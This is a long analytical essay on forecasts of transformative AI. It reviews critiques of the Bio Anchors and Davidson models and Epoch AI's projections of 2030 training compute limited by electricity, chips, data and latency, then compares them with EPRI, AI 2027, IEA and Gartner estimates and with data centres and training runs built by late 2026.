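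A few days later, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* sided with Yudkowsky on method. It argues that averaging guesses cancels errors only if each guess has some connection to the truth, and that the computation performed by ancient worms has none. Alexander had pointed out that the extreme anchors cancel and that the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same date. The reply compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but also allows for the return of Christ and a visit from aliens. The middle forecast might look reasonable, but a prime minister would doubt the process that produced it. David Roodman, who reviewed an early draft of the Bio Anchors report for Open Philanthropy in April 2020, had also objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

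Alexander's point shows that the worms had little effect on the result, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the remaining anchor is a network the size of a human brain.

The two sides also disagree about whether a change of method has already happened. According to the reply to Alexander, the recent gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they alter how ability grows with training compute. One commenter disagreed, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so the gain is small compared with the many orders of magnitude that came from training.

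### Which inputs proved wrong

Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was very good, partly by luck. The outcomes in the first three rows are based on Grok 4 and the H100 calculation from the start of the report, which counts only the chips' purchase price.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | About 1.9 × 10^18 |
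| Cost of that run | $1 billion | About $260 million |
| Efficiency gain from algorithms | About 1.3× a year | About 3× a year |

She overestimated the cost of a training run by a factor of roughly four and expected a dollar to buy about a fifth of the compute it actually did, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Her forecast is likely to do worse after 2025, because from that year her model assumes that affordable compute grows by only 1.9× a year, whereas Epoch AI has measured growth of 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020.

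The mistake that most hurt Cotra's forecast was her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each did as well as AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which meant that the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that progress was slower on the narrow task, because matching AlexNet had become easy and researchers had already found most of the savings, while methods for frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

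Cotra had warned readers that, of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that so much depended on a single paper about image classifiers. About two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that the model treated the halving times as fixed rather than uncertain and able to change. With a range of values for h, the model would have given early dates a higher probability.

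According to Astral Codex Ten, effective compute, which combines physical compute and algorithmic progress, grew 10.7× a year, compared with 3.6× in Cotra's and Davidson's models. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the gap comes from algorithms and the rest from physical compute.

It is tempting to conclude that one bad number spoiled an otherwise accurate forecast, and Alexander comes close to saying so. He writes that Davidson's model gives general AI in 2030 once it has Epoch AI's growth rates. Crox, who did the recalculation, found something less tidy:

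| Davidson's model with | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| A lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then assumed that growth would slow as training runs became too expensive, and estimated a mean date of 2030, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035. Full automation of the economy has not happened in 2026, so the earliest scenario has failed.

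The lower compute requirement matters as much as the growth rates, and it is based on a guess. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then added Davidson's gap. This lowered the estimated compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% possible. The recalculated model replaces the brain-based requirement with one that depends on an estimate of how far present systems are from general AI.

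Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) assess these models in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted by language models and directed and checked by human researchers. They accept the recalculated date of around 2030 as what this family of models implies given current data, but they criticize the models themselves. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and the step from brain-equivalent compute to general AI is an undemonstrated assumption. Davidson's additional inputs, such as how much research AI can automate, are just as uncertain and dominate his results. No outsider has systematically replicated either model or tried to find where it fails.

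In the worked example, a tenfold change in the biological estimates moves the crossing by four or five years, and moving it back by 20 years would take a change of about 50,000-fold. The review therefore overstates the problem when it warns that modest changes in these estimates can shift the date by decades.

Other kinds of forecast have also moved earlier, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. These shifts are weak confirmation, because forecasters read one another's work and Metaculus uses an easier definition of general AI than many others do.

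Corrected growth rates also change what Cotra's anchors imply. With algorithms improving 3× a year since 2020, Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet economic growth has not sped up tenfold, which counts against this lowest anchor. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7× a year, it will pass the median for the short-horizon anchor in about 2028, the medium-horizon anchor in 2031, the long-horizon anchor in 2033 and the evolution anchor in 2037. The lowest and highest of these medians differ by a factor of a billion but would be reached less than a decade apart, so the choice of anchor matters far less than whether chips, power and money can sustain that growth.

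## 2024 to 2026: projections of compute for 2030

Cotra assumed in her model that a developer with enough money could buy as much computing power as it wanted. By 2024 a frontier training run needed as much power as 23,000 American homes, and forecasters began to estimate how much electricity, chip output and data would be available for the rest of the decade.

Epoch AI published a detailed projection in 2024, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and this figure was growing about 4× a year. Six more years of growth at that rate would bring it to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that electricity, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency would each allow in 2030. Latency sets a minimum training time no matter how many chips a developer has. The estimates assumed that a run lasts two to nine months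 and that one developer can use only 10% to 40% of the available power or chips.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, FLOP (80% range) | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2 × 10^31 |

The middle value for chips is Epoch AI's median. The other three are the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale.

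### Electricity

Electricity limits how many chips can run at once. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the roughly 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B need 27 megawatts (MW). A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving it about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

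That is a lot for one place, since even a large aluminium smelter uses only about 1 GW. Epoch AI thought a single data centre campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A developer that wanted more would have to split the run between sites. Epoch AI estimated how much power it could find in the United States:

1. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year they would have about 90 GW by 2030.
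2. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023.
3. The developer with the largest share would control a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, which comes to 8 GW.

Over six months, 8 GW of power supports a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty in each step gives a power estimate of 2 to 45 GW.

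The distance between the sites matters little. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, then all of them exchange their results and update the model together. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre joining the main American data centre regions, and each update needs two trips. A 300-day run could therefore include about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Cable capacity is a tighter constraint, but Epoch AI estimated that it would still allow at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

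The weakest part of the estimate is step 2, because the power left for AI is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 12 GW would remain for AI, and if it grew 20%, about 60 GW would. Epoch AI also chose to assume that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast. Developers could afford to build more power supply, since even in 2030 it would cost only about 40% as much as the chips for a run. Building it in time would be harder, because a new transmission line takes about ten years, the average American power project had recently waited five years for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive.

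### Chip manufacturing

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100-equivalents working for six months at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations here, and an H100 can do 2 × 10^15 of them a second. If one developer gets a fifth of the supply, the world has to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips by printing circuits on silicon wafers, cutting the wafers up, and joining each chip to stacks of very fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory limited production. Wafers were plentiful, since the two million H100s expected that year would use about 5% of TSMC's capacity for chips of their class. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026. Epoch AI projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the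 last.

In the median case, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, for a single run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. As an extreme case, Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC had made only AI chips on its most advanced production lines from 2024 onwards, the limit would rise to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

The projection depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is the annual growth rate of production. Over six years, 30% growth multiplies output by about 5 and 100% growth by 64. The second, which the electricity estimate also uses, is that a developer devotes 80% of its chips to training. Epoch AI reasoned that developers should spend about as much compute on running models as on training them. If training compute quadruples every year, running last year's models takes only a quarter of this year's total, which leaves three quarters for training.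 Epoch AI rounded this up to 80%. The argument is partly circular because it assumes fourfold annual growth, and the study's purpose was to test whether that growth is feasible.

### Training data

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a developer should use about 20 training tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, this gives

training compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

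The compute estimate depends on the square of the number of tokens, so an error in the token count produces a larger error in compute. Epoch AI estimates that 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens of data will be available in 2030. That range spans a factor of about 50, and the resulting range for compute spans a factor of about 3,000.

The largest known training sets of 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had about 500 trillion. Training on the whole indexed web once would allow a run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected the web to grow by half by 2030, which would raise the limit to 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, so text alone would be nearly enough for the training run projected from the trend.

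Images and video could add more data. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video, and that each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text. It said that including them would triple the data and make the largest possible run ten times as large. But by its own figures, they would add 440 trillion tokens to 500 trillion, which would not quite double the data and would make the largest run about 3.5 times as large.

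Epoch AI called its conversion rate of 22 tokens "an extremely rough guess" and considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. Even if the rate is right, a model might learn little about reasoning from holiday videos. Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, could also run out of data at a tenth of the compute or less.

Epoch AI excluded synthetic data, which models generate, from its calculation. Synthetic data works well where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with computer code that can be tested. If a developer used one model to write the training data for another trained with ten times as much compute, the first model would have to reason at length to produce good enough data. Epoch AI estimated that generating this data would cost about as much as training the second model. A developer who could do this for every subject would no longer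 be limited by data, but would spend about twice as much. It is uncertain whether synthetic data works that widely, because models trained mostly on other models' output can get worse.

### The latency limit

More chips let a developer process more data at the same time, but some steps in training have to happen one after another. A batch of data passes through the model's layers in order and then back again, and the next batch has to wait until the model has been updated. Every layer takes a minimum time, because chips need a few microseconds to start a calculation and to exchange results with their neighbours. The whole run therefore takes at least

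minimum time = time per layer × number of layers × tokens / batch size

In Epoch AI's simplest case, each layer takes 120 microseconds and each batch contains 60 million tokens. A model with 700 trillion parameters and about 900 layers, trained on 14 quadrillion tokens, would need about 230 million batches of at least 0.11 seconds each. Training would therefore take a little over nine months even with unlimited chips. It would use 6 × 10^31 FLOP, and any larger run would take too long.

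The limit is lower in practice because a layer of such a large model has to be spread over many servers, and signals between servers are slower. With 300 million H100s working together, the time per layer rises to about 400 microseconds and the largest run falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

Larger batches would raise the latency limit, because training would need fewer of them. But beyond a critical size, adding more data to a batch barely improves each update, and nobody has measured that size for models this large. The figure of 60 million tokens comes from speculation about GPT-4. Epoch AI's final range also assumes that the critical size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. This conjecture raises the latency limit about tenfold, but even without it, the limit is far above those on power and chips.

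### What 2 × 10^29 FLOP would mean

Considering all four limits, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2.

Growth since then has kept the date plausible. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, training compute would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029 if it grew 4× a year, or in spring 2029 if it grew 5× a year.

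If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would achieve as much as one of 1.2 × 10^34 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, or about 40% of the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

### Power for a single run

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, approached the question from the demand side. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with Epoch AI, calculates how much power developers will need if training compute keeps growing:

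growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Training compute has recently grown about 4× a year, while each year chips have become 40% more efficient and training runs 26% longer. The power used for training has therefore grown 4 / (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27× a year, close to the 2.2× that EPRI and Epoch AI measured directly.

For the years to 2030 they kept compute growing at 4.2× a year and changed the other two inputs:

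- **Chip efficiency** improves by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure averages the trend for a broad set of chips (26%) and the trend for the nine most widely used AI chips (40%). The higher figure adds a one-time doubling from 8-bit arithmetic, spread over five years.
- **Run length** grows by 10% to 20% a year, down from 26% to 50%. Many runs already last over 100 days, and a developer that trains for much longer risks releasing a model that is out of date.

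Starting from 100 MW in spring 2025, these inputs give the following power for the largest run at the start of 2030:

| | Runs 10% longer each year | Runs 20% longer each year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 33% more efficient each year | 15 GW | 10 GW |
| Chips 52% more efficient each year | 8 GW | 5 GW |

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast 4 to 16 GW after also allowing for uncertainty in the growth of compute. Power grows faster than in the past mainly because training runs lengthen more slowly. A developer that can't spread the work over more months has to use more chips at once.

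But developers might accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. The 2.2× trend would then continue, and the largest run would need about 4 GW. More efficient chips also might not reduce power use as they do in the formula, since a developer short of power might use them to train a larger model with the same amount of electricity. The white paper doesn't model whether anyone can supply the power, and Epoch AI warned in its own summary that the upper end might not be feasible by 2030.

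### AI capacity worldwide

A single run uses only part of the world's AI computing. EPRI and Epoch AI put total AI capacity in 2025 at about 10 GW, half of it in the United States, and extended it to 2030 in several ways:

- If installed computing power keeps growing at its recent rate and chips become 40% more efficient each year, capacity reaches 120 GW.
- If chip production grows 70% a year, it reaches 140 GW.
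- If spending by the largest cloud companies keeps growing 40% a year, it reaches about 100 GW.
- If that spending grows only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, it reaches 60 GW.

Their conclusion that more than 100 GW is plausible therefore depends on spending that continues to grow by tens of per cent a year.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superhuman. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how much compute the companies in the scenario would have.

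Dean's forecast starts with about 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide in March 2025 and reaches 100 million by December 2027. This growth of 2.25× a year combines 1.35× from better chips and 1.65× from higher production. (In Epoch AI's study, one developer could use 100 million for a single training run in 2030.) Like Epoch AI, Dean expected packaging and memory to limit production at first, but he expected a shortage of wafers to slow production growth to about 1.25× a year after 2027. In Epoch AI's model, wafers have no significant effect before 2030. If Dean is right about wafers, Epoch AI's median for chips is probably too high.

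Dean projected that the leading company's share of the world's AI compute would rise from between 5% and 10% to between 15% and 20%, or 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. These chips would need about 10 GW, out of 60 GW for AI worldwide. The company would use its compute as follows:

| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
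| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Running models for customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring models | 2% | 4% |

The forecasts of the world's stock of compute and the company's share of it are based on public information about factories and purchases. Dean called the split of the company's compute among its uses "a best guess not an informed forecast", and it makes sense only within the scenario. In the scenario, experiments grow to 35% of the company's compute because AI researchers produce more ideas than the company can test. Customers get a smaller share because the company keeps its best models for its own research.

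The scenario's training runs are far above the trend. Its main model finishes training in March 2027 with 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about ten times what Epoch AI's fourfold growth implies for that date. The scenario projected that the first model in the series would use 10^27 FLOP by May 2025, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Epoch AI's projection depends heavily on its assumption that a developer could use 80% of its capacity for one run. According to Epoch AI's summary of the EPRI study, the power used for AI in 2025 was divided about equally between training, experiments and running models. If a developer in 2030 could use only a third of its capacity for one run, the middle value for electricity would fall from 2 × 10^29 FLOP to about 8 × 10^28. At the 20% in Dean's split, it would fall to 5 × 10^28. With growth of 4× a year, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would come about eight months later in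 the first case and a year later in the second, provided that supply keeps up.

### Electricity forecasts from 2026

Energy analysts forecast the electricity consumption of all data centres, including those that host websites and store files. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in April 2026, projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. It projects that consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple over the same period, growing by about 25% a year on average, after growing by 50% in 2025.

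The IEA had made nearly the same projection for 2030 a year earlier. Investment had boomed since then, but supply had tightened. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks. The agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. It considers faster growth more likely after 2030, once investment has relieved some of these shortages.

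Gartner (2026), a business research company, expected more growth. In June it forecast over 1,200 TWh for 2030, up from 447 TWh in 2025. Seven months earlier, Gartner (2025) had forecast 980 TWh for 2030. The total rises so fast because the consumption of AI servers, excluding cooling, is forecast to grow from 95 TWh in 2025 to 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027, while that of conventional servers barely changes.

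Comparing these forecasts with those in gigawatts takes some care because few data centres run at full power all the time. One that drew 1 GW all year would use 8.76 TWh. Gartner also forecasts 290 GW of power demand in 2030. Data centres would use 1,200 TWh in a year if they drew about half that on average, so the 290 GW is presumably closer to peak capacity.

EPRI and Epoch AI assume that AI data centres run at about 70% of capacity. At that rate, growth from 10 GW to 100 GW would add about 550 TWh a year. The IEA expects all data centres to add only 465 TWh, so its central projection is too low for 100 GW of AI capacity by 2030 unless the chips are idle much more often. Gartner's forecast of an increase of over 750 TWh would allow that much capacity.

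Gartner's figures also roughly agree with Dean's 60 GW for AI in late 2027. If AI servers account for a proportional share of cooling and other overheads, they use about 395 TWh that year, which requires about 64 GW of capacity at 70% utilisation. The agreement is partly accidental, because the same calculation for 2025 gives 24 GW, well above Dean's 15 GW. Gartner probably counts more servers as AI servers, and it expects their number to grow more slowly.

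### What is possible and what companies will buy

Some forecasts in this table concern what the world could supply, others what developers would need to stay on trend, and others what companies will buy and switch on.

| Source | Quantity and date | Forecast | Main assumptions | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest training run, 2030 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Power supply grows as utilities expect; one run gets about a quarter of AI capacity | Feasible |
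| EPRI, 2025 | Power for the largest run, 2030 | 4–16 GW | Compute grows 4.2× a year; no limit on supply | Needed to stay on trend |
| EPRI, 2025 | AI capacity worldwide, 2030 | Over 100 GW | 10 GW in 2025, growing 60–70% a year | Trend in supply and spending |
| Dean, 2025 | AI chips worldwide, December 2027 | 100 million H100-equivalents | Production grows 1.65× a year and chips improve 1.35× | Produced and bought |
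| Dean, 2025 | Leading company, December 2027 | 15–20 million H100-equivalents, 10 GW | Its share of the world's compute roughly triples | Bought |
| Gartner, November 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | 980 TWh | AI servers use 44% of the total | Bought and used |
| IEA, April 2026 | All data centres, 2030 | 950 TWh | Bottlenecks hold back near-term growth | Bought and used |
| Gartner, June 2026 | All data centres, 2030 | Over 1,200 TWh | Demand for AI servers keeps rising despite scarce power | Bought and used |

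Epoch AI's estimate could be right even if nobody trains a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, because developers may have had the means and chosen not to use them. The study explicitly excluded their willingness to pay. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* starts from industry projections of server shipments, so its forecast would be wrong if orders fell, even if every factory and power station were ready. Dean's forecast combines the two approaches by basing the world total on factory production and assuming that buyers will take all of it, at a cost of about $1 trillion in 2027.

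Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost around $200 billion. In 2024 this cost looked like the main reason to doubt that anyone would attempt one. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to invest 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion, though this money pays for many data centres and most of it does not go to any single training run. The companies can no longer fund the expansion from their own balance sheets, so its pace now also depends on how much lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

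## What had been built by late 2026

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* implied 18 or 19 million by then, so it was close over its first nine months. Some of the chips sold were not yet running, because buyers need time to install them. The chips in operation were equivalent to about 16 million H100s if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

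### Chip sales

Epoch AI infers these sales from revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. It estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025. Each has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they are equivalent to 1.37 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.16 to 1.61 million. Three years earlier, in the first quarter of H100 sales, Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s. The figures for Huawei are much less reliable because Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's chips, and it warns readers not to take the ranges for these figures too literally.

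Epoch AI presents its estimate of 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval: 2.7× to 4.1×) as growth in total capacity, but it fitted that rate to quarterly sales. The rate of 2.5× a year since 2024 was also fitted to quarterly sales, and is lower mainly because it excludes the surge of 2023.

Total capacity is a separate quantity, and it slows down later than sales do. Suppose chipmakers sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year and 6 in the second, and that sales then grow 2.5× a year:

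| Year | Sold that year | Total sold so far | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7× |

In year 4, the total is still growing faster than sales because the years before the surge added so little. Something similar happened in 2025, when the world's total computing power tripled while newly installed computing power grew 2.7×. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the total will also fall towards 2.5×. Forecasters should be careful about extending the higher rate, because the difference between 3.3× and 2.5× annual growth compounds to a factor of four over five years.

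Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026 included no sales of its new Rubin chips. Sales of Google's chips show no such lull. Epoch AI reports that their supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. The number of chips rose by only 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

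### The largest data centres

Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI lists these successive records for a single site:

| Date | Data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
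| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |

The record has doubled every seven months. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the computing power of the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee would take the lead in July with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By November the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* called it the largest AI data centre in the world.

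The record for power capacity has doubled more slowly, every ten months. At these rates, computing power grows 3.3× a year and electrical power 2.3×, so computing power per watt grows about 1.4× a year. That matches the 40% annual gain in chip efficiency that EPRI and Epoch AI used in their projections. New Carlisle had about 1.1 GW of capacity when it had roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $35 billion.

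Power figures are easy to misread because some cover only the chips and others cover the whole facility. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and power distribution. It also cautions that a site may be running many jobs at once rather than a single training run.

Companies' construction plans imply somewhat slower growth. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growing to that size from 1.1 million in July 2026 would mean doubling about every ten months instead of every seven. Companies may still enlarge their plans or add sites, because building can be very fast. Colossus 2 went from no working capacity in February 2025 to about 280,000 H100-equivalents that October.

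Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### How much the leading developers use

The owner of a data centre is often not the company that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each developer had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

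| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is one of the most reliable because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power capacity into a number of chips, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each, a customer that added 100 MW would have 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s. A second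 method, based on OpenAI's cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which agrees well with the first.

The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It relies on a 1.4 GW figure from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could explain the difference. Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips, so a total of over a million is plausible.

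The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

### Testing the training trend

The highest published estimate of training compute is 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Our World in Data reports from Epoch AI's database. OpenAI released it in September 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The growth rate is

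(9.4 × 10^26 / 2.1 × 10^25)^(1/3.5) ≈ 3.0× a year

That is slower than the 4.3× a year that Our World in Data gives for notable models since 2010, and well below Epoch AI's 5× for frontier language models since 2020. To reach the projected 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the record would have to grow about 3.5× a year from Astra's level. At 3× a year, it would reach 1.1 × 10^29 by then and 2 × 10^29 in mid-2031, about half a year later than projected. But the 3× rate is uncertain. A threefold error in either model's estimate would change the rate to 2.2× or 4.1×, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 is much wider than that.

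Growth since Grok 4 looks slower still. Astra used about 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. That works out to growth of 1.7× a year. If the record had grown 4× a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026.

The record is too incomplete for this to be good evidence of a slowdown. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None is for an Anthropic model, even though Anthropic had over a million H100-equivalents. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, about 40% more than Astra. I would treat the highest published estimate as a lower limit on the largest run so far.

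Training compute has also grown unevenly from one model to the next. Each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that to continue this pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that a larger run would have taken longer and that competition left OpenAI little time. The article also correctly predicted that OpenAI would probably return to larger runs with GPT-6.

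The hardware details OpenAI and Nvidia have disclosed fit the estimate for Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need about 108 days to perform 9.4 × 10^26 operations, which is a normal length for a frontier training run. (The article also refers to 100,000 server racks, but with 72 GPUs in each, those would have nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.) This check may not be fully independent, because Epoch AI may have used the same number of chips in its estimate.

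Those 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, which has grown since then. Epoch AI's projection for 2030 assumed that a developer would use 80% of its capacity for one run, while Dean assumed 20% for late 2027. The share used to train Astra looks much closer to Dean's assumption.

Developers could therefore train much larger models with the chips they already have. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected, it could repeat Astra's training in about 25 days. OpenAI may soon use more of its capacity for such training, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. A run as long as Astra's on that many chips of the same type would use 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. If OpenAI released the resulting model by September 2027, the record would have grown fourfold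 in a year.

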